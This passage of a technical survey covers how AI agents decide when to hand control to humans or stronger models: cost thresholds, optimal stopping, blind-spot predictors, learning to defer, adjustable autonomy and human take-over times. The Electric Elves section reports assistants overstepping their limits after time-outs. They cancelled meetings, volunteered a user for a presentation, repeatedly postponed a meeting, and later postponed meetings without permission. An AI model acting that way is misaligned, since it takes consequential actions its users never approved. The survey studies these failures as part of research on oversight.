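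Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the threshold could be changed where errors are worse than questions. In 2020 they left a method for setting it to future work. A threshold set this way would have removed the need to match a base rate, but it might not have prevented the failure. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have an area of 0.96 even if all its probabilities are ten times too low. With such a classifier, the agent would still ask for help too rarely.

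### Deciding now or a step later

The cost rule treats each decision as if it were the only one, but the agent can often take another step, learn something, and decide then. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the value of this option for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through an answer. This is a handover because the small model doesn't get the task back.

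At each step t of T, the small model has a belief B, the probability that its finished answer would be correct. Each step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and the larger model is correct with probability q. At the last step, the small model should hand over if

B < q − γ/L.

This is the cost rule again, with p = 1 − B, e = 1 − q and c = γ.

Before the last step, a one-step rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone. Its threshold is q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L. The last term is the penalty for the remaining steps, so the threshold is highest at the start. In Shaikh's main simulation, T = 40, κ = 0.002, γ = 0.15, L = 1 and q = 0.9, which gives a threshold of 0.828 at the first step and 0.75 at the last. The small model would answer 60% of tasks correctly, so the belief that its answer will be correct starts at 0.6. The one-step rule hands over 62% of tasks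 after a single token (a word or part of a word).

A simplified case shows why this is too hasty. At B = 0.6, finishing alone has an expected cost of 0.40, ignoring the small cost of the steps, while handing over has a lower cost of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Waiting can lower the expected cost further. If one more step, at a cost of 0.002, would reveal whether the answer was going to be correct, the small model would need to hand over only 40% of the time, and its expected cost would be 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.102.

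An optimal stopping rule takes this into account by working backwards from the last step. If V_t(B) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, then at every step before the last

V_t(B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})]}.

The first term is the loss from handing over now. The second is the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss afterwards if the agent chooses well. Shaikh proves the best policy has a single threshold at each step, assuming the evidence from different steps is independent once the outcome is fixed. In the simulation, this threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75.

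The accuracy and compute figures below are Shaikh's, and the total adds a cost of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Rule | Accuracy | Compute cost | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| One-step rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

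Optimal stopping clearly beats the one-step rule, handing over 40% of tasks instead of 68%. It barely beats a constant threshold that Shaikh tuned by trial and error, so most of the benefit seems to come from updating the belief and not handing over too early. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from the accuracies above 90.1%, which arise because the simulated larger model is right 90% of the time on every task, however hard.

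Waiting helps here because each new token adds information and a half-written answer harms no one. But driving for another second doesn't help a car tell an ambulance from a white car, and it keeps the ambulance stuck behind it. In Shaikh's model, the best time to hand over also depends on the penalty for each step. When that penalty is 0.02 instead of 0.002, the best threshold is close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the small model should hand over almost immediately.

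### How far the rules depend on calibration

In practice the agent has only an estimate of B, written B̂. Shaikh proves that if the agent uses the one-step threshold, the average extra cost of relying on the estimate is at most

L × E|B − B̂|,

the loss from a mistake multiplied by the average error in the belief. The estimate changes the decision only when B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The true belief is then no further from the threshold than from the estimate, and the costs of the two choices differ by L times the distance to the threshold. With L = 100, beliefs that are off by 0.02 on average cost at most 2 per decision, the price of one question in the earlier example.

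The bound is looser at any other threshold. In Shaikh's counterexample, the threshold is 0.5, the true belief is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51. With L = 1, the formula above would limit the extra loss to 0.02, but it is actually 0.26.

Shaikh concludes that improving calibration helps more than improving the decision rule. In a simulation to test this, some failing answers gave the same signals as successful ones. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model's rate of handing over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more handovers were needed.

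The bound offers limited reassurance about blind spots because it compares the agent with an ideal agent that receives the same signals. Suppose a car estimates a 99.9% chance that its action is correct whenever it is next to a large white vehicle, and this estimate is accurate on average. By Shaikh's measure, the car has no avoidable cost, even when it blocks an ambulance.

Calibration alone is also too weak a test. If 5% of an agent's actions are unacceptable, a predictor that gives every action a 5% chance of being unacceptable is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent would always ask if the threshold were 3% and never ask if it were 6%. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the action was unacceptable, 0 if not), which also penalises predictions that fail to distinguish unacceptable actions from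 acceptable ones.

In the simulation, 25 labelled answers gave estimates good enough to bring the penalty within about 1% of the ideal. But the small model got 40% of its answers wrong, so a sample of 25 contained many failures. If the dangerous variant of an observation turns up once in a thousand visits, 25 visits will almost always contain none.

### A test on real models

Shaikh also tried the approach on two small open-weight programming models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, using 257 short programming tasks. The belief came from a statistical model of how uncertain the smaller model had been about its tokens so far. At the start of an answer, it separated successes from failures no better than guessing (an area under the curve of 0.51), but this rose to 0.76 by the end. An agent that stops early to save effort therefore relies on weaker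 evidence.

With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. Together, the two models generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. Finishing every answer before deciding whether to hand over took about 43% more tokens to reach similar accuracy. These figures weight both models' tokens equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters, so the real saving is smaller. Shaikh did not test the optimal stopping rule on these models.

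The test also shows that the helper's overall error rate can be too low a value for e. The larger model failed 19% of all the tasks but 44% of those the small model got wrong (43 of 97). A rule that sets e at 0.19 for every task would overestimate how much the larger model can help with the hardest ones.

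## Giving control to whoever is less likely to err

The cost rule uses one number, e, for the helper's chance of error. But a person who reacts well to ambulances may drive badly near trucks, so the right value of e depends on the situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) therefore train two predictors, one for the agent's blind spots and one for the human's, and give control to the agent or the human, whichever is predicted to be less likely to err. This amounts to the cost rule with no penalty for handovers (c = 0) and a separate e for every state.

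The paper defines human and agent blind spots the same way, by how far an action falls short of the best one. In the doctoral thesis *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, Ramakrishnan (2019) attributes both kinds to selective attention, meaning that the agent and the human each attend to only some of what they can perceive.

### Three worlds

The agent learns in a simulator that has cars and trucks but no ambulances. It practises there until its actions are optimal, and then drives much better than a person.

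The human demonstrates the task in the "demo world", a restricted part of the real world where they feel comfortable. In the driving example, the person avoids highways full of trucks and vans but knows how to react to an ambulance. The real world contains both trucks and ambulances, and neither driver has experienced all of it. The system gets no rewards from the demonstrations or the real world, so it has to find both drivers' blind spots by comparing how they behave.

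It starts by looking for features that the human uses and the agent ignores:

1. A logistic regression learns to predict the human's actions from everything the agent can perceive. The result is a rough copy of the human's policy.
2. The system keeps the features to which the regression gives a non-zero weight, since the human seems to rely on them.
3. It combines these with the features the agent already uses. It then removes the human's extra features one at a time, as long as the predictions of the human's actions get no worse.

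The last step removes duplicates. If the agent already measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, a camera-based car detector adds nothing. The remaining features, such as one that detects ambulances, are the missing features.

### From disagreements to two predictors

The system then labels states from the simulator and the demonstrations:

| Source of the state | What the system finds | Agent's label | Human's label |
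| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | The human's predicted action is nearly as good as the agent's | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | The human's predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstrations | The two actions agree | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | They disagree, and a missing feature is present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstrations | They disagree, and no missing feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

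In the simulator, the agent has learned the value of every action, so it can measure how much worse the human's action would be. In the demonstrations, it can observe only that the human's action differs from its own. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally wherever it uses all the relevant features, so they treat a disagreement as the human's mistake when no feature is missing.

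Simulated data is plentiful and demonstrations are scarce. If the system trained on the raw mixture, human blind spots would look far too common. To correct for this, it estimates three shares of the real world: a, where only the agent has a blind spot; h, where only the human has one; and n, where neither does. The researchers assume that the simulator contains only states of types h and n, and the demo world only states of types a and n. This gives three equations:

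- share of human blind spots in the simulator = h/(h + n)
- share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations = a/(a + n)
- a + h + n = 1

Suppose that 25% of simulator states are human blind spots and 40% of demonstrated states are agent blind spots. Then h is 1/6, a is 1/3 and n is 1/2. The system resamples its data to match these shares and trains two random forests. One estimates p_a, the probability that the current state is an agent blind spot, and the other estimates p_h, the probability that it is a human blind spot.

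At every state, the agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h. Otherwise the human acts.

### Ambulances, trucks and both at once

Here is how the rule might work on a highway, with invented probabilities:

| Nearby vehicles | p_a | p_h | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars only | 0.03 | 0.05 | Agent |
| An ambulance | 0.80 | 0.05 | Human |
| A truck | 0.03 | 0.70 | Agent |
| An ambulance and a truck | 0.80 | 0.70 | Human |

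In the first three rows, the rule does what a designer would want. In the last row, it puts the human in control even though this is probably a blind spot for the human too. It has no option to slow down or stop, because it only compares the two probabilities.

The rule also compares only how likely the agent and the human are to err, without considering how serious each error would be. If p_a is 0.1 and p_h is 0.2, the agent stays in control even if its mistake would delay an ambulance and the human's would only be an unnecessary lane change.

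### Results in Catcher and on the highway

In this paper's version of Catcher, fruit varied in colour and size. The agent trained on red and blue fruit of a single size and learned to ignore size. The "human", a second policy trained by Q-learning in the demo world, saw only blue fruit, some large and some small. Large blue fruit were therefore blind spots for the agent, and small red fruit were blind spots for the "human". In the other test, the driver had to avoid other vehicles on a three-lane highway, and the simulator left out ambulances. No people took part in either test.

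Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their method with the agent alone, the human alone and an "optimal" handover. For the optimal handover, they trained another agent in the real world, with access to rewards, to choose only whether the original agent or the human should act at each state.

They varied the agent's share of the blind spots. In Catcher, where they kept the total constant, their method earned almost as much as the optimal handover and far more than either driver alone. It also left the agent in control more often than the optimal handover did. The highway results were similar, except that rewards fell as the agent's blind spots became more common. With many ambulances around, whoever took over sometimes had no safe action left.

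This is a strong result for a method that used no real-world reward. But the researchers built both tests so that the two drivers had complementary weaknesses, which the method assumes.

### How red trees gave the human full control

The highway test also included a misleading cue, tree colour, which had no bearing on how to drive. All the trees were green in the simulator and red in the demo world and the real world. The full method discarded tree colour because it didn't help predict the human's actions. Given enough demonstrations, the method matched the optimal handover in both games.

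Without feature selection, the system always handed control to the human, so it earned only what the human earned alone. It had learned to associate red trees with the agent's blind spots, and every real state had red trees.

The labelling rules may explain how this happened. If tree colour counts as a missing feature, then every demonstrated state has one, and every disagreement is labelled as a blind spot for the agent rather than the human. The human's blind-spot labels then come only from the simulator, where the trees are green. The predictors can learn from this data that red trees mean danger for the agent but not for the human.

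### Why the method beat the "optimal" handover

In another highway test, the simulated human also made random mistakes outside its blind spots. Rewards fell as these mistakes became more frequent, but the blind-spot method now did better than the optimal handover.

This is because the optimal handover was trained with a driver who made no random mistakes, and it kept relying on the driver as if that were still true. If the researchers had retrained it with the error-prone driver, it would presumably have done at least as well as their method.

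The blind-spot method also had no advance information about the mistakes, but it could estimate them from the demonstrations. Random slips don't correlate with any feature, so they raise p_h a little everywhere. If the human errs at random 20% of the time, p_h is about 0.2 in ordinary traffic and the agent keeps control, but the human still takes over near an ambulance, where p_a is 0.8.

The comparison also leaves out any penalty for switching, so control could change at every step. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) penalizes each switch. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) also retrain the machine while learning who should act. In one of their simulated driving tests, the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass. Together they did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the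 time. In another test, the human briefly overlooked cars just after taking over, and the system learned to avoid handovers at such moments.

### Dangers that neither driver notices

Feature selection keeps a feature only if the human's actions depend on it. This removes tree colour, but it would also remove a real danger that the human ignores. Suppose neither driver pays attention to temporary lane closures. Both drive on, and because their actions agree, the system labels the state safe for both. The two predictors then return low probabilities, and the agent drives into the closed lane. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that they don't handle shared blind spots, and their three equations don't cover them.

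Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They compared the most common answer among three people with the answer of an AI model, Sonnet. The people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, only the model was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on about 22%.

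Both were wrong on the remaining 22%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%. When the model was wrong, the people were wrong 63% of the time, compared with 37.5% overall. The same pattern appeared when Shaikh's small programming model passed tasks to a larger one. Shi and colleagues chose questions that were hard for both, so we can infer little about driving from the 22%.

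Showing people the AI's suggestions may make their errors overlap more with the AI's. On questions the model got wrong, people who saw its top candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people who answered unaided. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Still, it is a reason to be wary of showing the agent's intended action to a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

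The method can also miss a danger that the human does react to, because it needs some feature that correlates with the danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy feature that predicts 30% of ambulances, which would let the system learn to hand over control in those cases. For the other 70%, the system would either find no disagreement in the demonstrations or attribute it to human error, and the agent would keep driving.

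### Two honest estimates can produce a bad choice

Choosing whoever reports the lower risk can be unsafe even when both reports are calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that, for decisions with two possible answers, any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same party. A rule that follows one party can safely switch to the other only when the other is completely certain.

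An invented example shows how this can happen. Each row covers 100 cases, and the agent decides when the risks are equal:

| Agent's stated risk | Human's stated risk | Agent's errors | Human's errors | Errors if the lower risk decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All 400 cases | | 80 | 80 | 100 |

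Both parties are perfectly calibrated. The agent states a risk of 10% in 200 cases and errs in 20 of them, and it states 30% in the other 200 and errs in 60. The human's figures are the same. Following the rule leads to 100 errors, while following either party throughout would lead to 80. The agent's 10% is right on average, but when the two disagree about the risk, the more confident one is the one that errs.

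Peng and colleagues say that avoiding this requires data on how the two parties err together. The 2019 method has some, because it compares the drivers on the same states and both predictors use the same features. If each predictor gave the exact probability of error for every combination of features, choosing the driver with the lower probability would always be right. Random forests trained on a few noisy labels only approximate these probabilities, and when both drivers make the same error, there is no disagreement to learn from. The theorem applies more directly to a car that compares its own predictor with the driver's stated confidence.

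Tests with people suggest that choosing whoever is less likely to err rarely improves accuracy much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used calibrated confidence to choose between human answers and those of GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so the method captured very little of the possible gain. The main obstacle was that the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

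Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. They also tested a router that used the content of the question, which is closer to the 2019 method. It found more of the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers.

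### Separating a person's blind spots from their slips

The simulated humans had clearly defined blind spots. For a more realistic test, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, had people study a menu for two minutes and then prepare 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. They deliberately created a blind spot by using salt and sugar that looked the same. About 24% of actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for only 7 of those percentage points, and other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient, accounted for the remaining 17.

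A statistical model then estimated from each person's actions which ingredients that person couldn't identify. It found the exact set about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. A version that assumed people almost never slip did very poorly, because it counted ordinary mistakes as extra blind spots.

Unlike the 2019 method, this model had information about the best action in every state and about which of the person's actions were errors. A system that has only disagreements to work with would probably be even worse at distinguishing a driver who can't handle trucks from one who is occasionally careless. The distinction affects who should drive, because carelessness raises the risk everywhere, while a blind spot for trucks raises it only near them.

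### Helpers whose reliability changes

The 2019 predictor for the human also assumes that the same person in the same state is always equally reliable. Later work on learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a decision to an expert, drops this assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning.

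The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and uses this record and the time pattern it learned in training to decide whether to defer to the expert. On image classification with experts simulated to follow the accuracy curves of three real annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. In a replay of those annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

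Most of the benefit came from the time pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert worsened results by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, as a driver might after a bad night's sleep.

Handovers can also tire the helper. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) include the number of cases the human has handled so far in the state. Their simulated expert improves slightly over the first few cases and then tires, so a handover that helps now can do harm later. If p_a is 0.06 and p_h is 0.05, the 2019 rule gives the driver control because this prevents an average of one error per hundred handovers, even if the driver will then be less alert when an ambulance appears.

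On four image datasets, their method was more accurate than earlier ones that assume the expert's accuracy stays constant, whatever share of the cases the AI handled. But the simulated fatigue was severe. On one dataset, the expert's accuracy started at 70% to 90% and could fall to between 40% and 50%, while the AI alone scored 65%. Planning around a milder decline would improve accuracy less.

All of these systems need current information about the helper, and they get it only by handing over control. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* points out, a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert recovers. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through exploration. It usually makes the choice that looks best, but with a small probability it picks at random among its own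 possible answers and the experts available at the time.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total extra loss over T decisions compared with the best fixed rule of the same kind grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per decision therefore shrinks slowly as T grows, and making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many decisions.

For a car, exploring would mean sometimes giving control to the driver who looks more likely to make a mistake. The car could limit these trials to quiet roads, but then it would learn little about how the person copes with an ambulance.

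## When the human is slow, busy or absent

Giving a decision to whoever is less likely to err assumes that they can act at once. But a person may be reading, out of the room or asleep, and the situation keeps changing until they respond. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports this problem in Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that did office chores for the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California.

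Each researcher had an assistant called Friday. It rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, put the user forward for presentations and ordered lunch. Friday often had uncertain information about where its user was or what they intended to do. The user usually made better decisions than Friday, but might not answer when asked.

### Why a single transfer of control failed

The first version of Friday learned two decision trees (chains of simple tests) from its user's past choices. One tree chose an action, and the other decided whether to leave the choice to the user. If so, Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

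The researchers added a time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user had not answered within five minutes. This led to new failures:

- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.
- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.
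- One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time-out gave control back to the agent in exactly the cases where it had learned not to decide alone. The five-minute limit was also arbitrary. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but about an hour on a handheld device.

### Planning for no answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a strategy, a planned sequence of steps such as "ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide". To compare strategies, their model needs four ingredients:

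- Q_H and Q_A, the expected value of a decision by the human and by the agent, including the harm from a wrong one
- P(t), the probability density of the human answering at time t
- W(t), the cost to everyone else of having waited until time t
- the time that a postponement buys, and its cost

If the agent asks, waits until time T and then decides for itself, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A − W(T)].

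The first part covers the case where the human answers in time. The second covers the case where no answer comes, so everyone waits the full period and the agent then makes its own decision, which is usually worse.

The best waiting time varies. Suppose, for example, that the first minute of waiting causes a loss of 0.15 and the loss doubles with each further minute. Another minute is worth waiting if the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be, exceeds the loss for that minute.

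| Where the user is | Chance of an answer each minute | Advantage of the human's decision | Value of waiting a minute | Best waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At their desk, routine meeting | 1 in 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 3 minutes |
| At their desk, important meeting | 1 in 5 | 40 | 8.00 | 6 minutes |
| Away, routine meeting | 1 in 60 | 4 | 0.07 | None |
| Away, important meeting | 1 in 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 3 minutes |

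In the last row, the user will probably not answer within three minutes, and the agent would then have to make an important decision that it is bad at making. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes gives the user about a 22% chance of answering during the delay, which is worth almost 9 points. If postponing loses 3 points, the agent should postpone. For the routine meeting, the same delay would be worth less than 1 point, so the agent should decide without waiting.

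In the model, gaining extra time for the user to answer is most valuable when the chance of an answer is moderate. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers won't use it. If the loss from each further minute of waiting never rises and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely.

The researchers built these trade-offs into an MDP. Its states record who has control, whether the user has answered, the time, the user's location and the status of the meeting. Friday's actions include asking, waiting, postponing the meeting, and announcing that the user will or won't attend. With about 2,800 states for each meeting, a standard algorithm can find the best action in each state. For some meetings, the resulting policy was to ask, wait if there was no answer, and then postpone by 15 minutes without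 permission.

The MDP increased the penalty with each postponement of a meeting and allowed at most three, so Friday could no longer postpone one 50 times. Users could also set hard limits. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require Friday to ask in particular situations, regardless of the calculation's result.

### Seven months in an office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. After the MDP replaced the decision trees, none of the four kinds of serious failure happened again. Friday's remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

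The model's estimates show why waiting indefinitely had worked so badly. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected value was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked and eventually took back control. When the meeting was large and the user had only a passive role and was away from the department, asking first was no better than deciding alone.

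As the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the policy first asked the user in more states and then in fewer. When the penalty was small, a wrong decision did little harm, so Friday could act alone. When it was very large, Friday could safely rule out postponing. Asking the user was most useful at intermediate penalties, where the right choice was least clear.

This is evidence that the approach can work in daily use, but there was no control group and the researchers were among the users. The MDP treated any answer from a user as correct. People also adapted to the software, and some arrived a minute or two early in case their assistant marked them as late and postponed the meeting.

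A strategy doesn't always need an MDP. The circumstances were similar each time Friday had to choose a presenter from the volunteers, so the researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code that asked a human and later took back control. In a replay of three past cases, the code closed the bidding at nearly the same times.

### Including the cost of help in the plan

Friday planned around one decision at a time. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) plan a whole task, and the plan specifies how much human involvement each action will need. Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

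| Level | What the human does | Feedback the agent can receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override or silence |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

A human feedback model estimates how likely each human response is for a given state, action and level. It also includes the cost to the human and an estimate of where the human will take the system after an override. The planner then chooses an action and a level together to minimise the expected total cost of reaching the goal, including the cost of help.

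Suppose a delivery robot incurs a penalty of 1 for crossing a road by itself, 1 for requesting approval and 5 for having a person take it across. If the person approves 90% of requests and takes the robot across after a refusal, requesting approval has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.4. If the person approves only 10%, the expected penalty is 5.6, so the robot should skip the approval request and ask the person to take it across. In that case, a detour with a penalty of 4 would be better still.

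The system may use only the levels of autonomy that its designers allow in each situation, and it needs a person's permission to try a new one. In one test, a car must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it pulls out, it can stop and ask for approval. Waiting for an answer in the oncoming lane is unsafe, so the designers removed that option there. The car must either drive under supervision or have a human drive.

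Basich and colleagues measured the share of states in which the system chose the level that would be cheapest if it knew exactly how the human would respond. They ran each of three simulated experiments ten times:

- **A delivery robot with one fixed route.** After 150 trips, it chose the best level in almost all the states it could still reach and about 90% of all states. This took about 275 pieces of feedback. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150, it never did, and acted unsupervised 87.5% of the time.
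- **The same robot with random routes.** It chose the best level in almost every state after 450 trips and about 375 pieces of feedback.
- **The car passing an obstacle.** It reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, most of them from the first 20 attempts. It ended up passing the obstacle entirely unsupervised.

The system quickly learned where it could do without help, but the researchers left tests with people on a real vehicle to future work. They also proved that the system eventually finds the optimal level in every situation, provided that the human is consistent, their feedback follows a stable pattern, the system keeps encountering every situation, and the human is willing to permit the levels it must pass through on the way.

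They discuss what amounts to a blind spot, in which a robot can open doors that push but not doors that pull, and can't tell them apart. A person who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to the robot to answer at random. The proof still applies, and the robot may settle on a low level of autonomy.

Rare dangers are harder to handle. The planner evaluates unsupervised action using the agent's own model of what will happen next. If that model contains no ambulances, driving on appears free of risk, and only the human's refusal to permit unsupervised driving prevents it. A person who has approved the action hundreds of times may well grant that permission. A blind-spot predictor could give the planner the missing risk estimate.

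The model also leaves out how control passes to the human, which Basich and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) had already modelled it for semi-autonomous cars. In their planner, an upper layer chooses the route and decides whether the human or the car should drive each part of it, and a lower layer manages each transfer. The lower layer is a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which the agent can't observe the full state and has to estimate it. Here the car uses the driver's responses to its messages to estimate whether the driver is ready.

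### When the agent should take control back

An agent also needs a rule for ending a handover. If it calls for help when its risk is above 10% and takes control back when the risk is below that, control can switch repeatedly as the risk varies slightly around 10%. The paddle in the earlier Catcher example did much the same when it asked for help, moved away from the bad fruit and then moved straight back towards it.

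Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use separate conditions for the two decisions. Their method trains robots to imitate a person and lets the robot call that person when it needs help, both during training and afterwards. The robot calls if either of these is true:

- The state is unfamiliar. To test this, the method trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how much their actions differ.
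- The state is risky. A learned model estimates how likely the robot is to complete the task from there.

The robot gets control back only when its intended action is close to what the person is doing and its estimated risk is below a second, lower threshold.

The person sets a target rate for help requests, such as 1% of steps, and the method chooses the thresholds to match. The robot then asks for help in the riskiest 1% and the most unfamiliar 1% of the states it has visited, but gets control back only when its risk is below the median. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, unfamiliar states triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risky states at 0.79%. Each rate was close to the target, but the total of 1.94% was almost twice the target.

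Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on the person by adding the switching delay to the average length of an intervention, then multiplying by the number of interventions. If switching takes 10 steps, four interventions of 5 steps each have a burden of 60, while one intervention of 20 steps has a burden of 30, even though the person does 20 steps of work in both cases.

In a user study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. The study compared ThriftyDAgger with two earlier methods in which the robot calls for help, and with HG-DAgger, in which the person watches all the robots and chooses when to step in.

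| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game | Not measured |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. LazyDAgger is essentially SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for giving control back to the robot. It needed fewer than half as many interventions as SafeDAgger for almost as many human actions, and the robots completed more tasks. With only ten participants, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

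ThriftyDAgger's conditions for calling a person would miss many blind spots, because an ambulance that looks like a white car to the system is not unfamiliar, and the risk estimate averages over ambulances and white cars. Its conditions for returning control are more promising. While the person is pulling over, the car would have driven on, so their actions differ and the person keeps control, even though the car can't detect the reason for stopping. But if the person drives straight for a few seconds while looking for somewhere to stop, the actions match and the car could take control back too soon.

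A newer method has outperformed ThriftyDAgger at training agents. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a model to predict when the expert would object to the agent's action. The model also passes each predicted objection back to the states that lead up to it, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. With the same amount of expert help, agents trained this way succeeded in 82% of simulated drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The rate fell to 57% without the step that passes objections back.

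However, Cai and colleagues used simulated experts and tested the finished agents without help, so their results don't replace the user study. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents ThriftyDAgger as its example of a robot that requests help. It notes that the method depends on accurate estimates of unfamiliarity and risk.

### How long drivers take to respond

The simulated experts in these tests take over instantly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements for human drivers, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a warning or a critical event. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

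Several factors changed the average response time within studies:

| Condition | Change in average response time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Having more time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 seconds |

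The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers also seem to use extra time when they have it, so a slow response doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't have responded faster.

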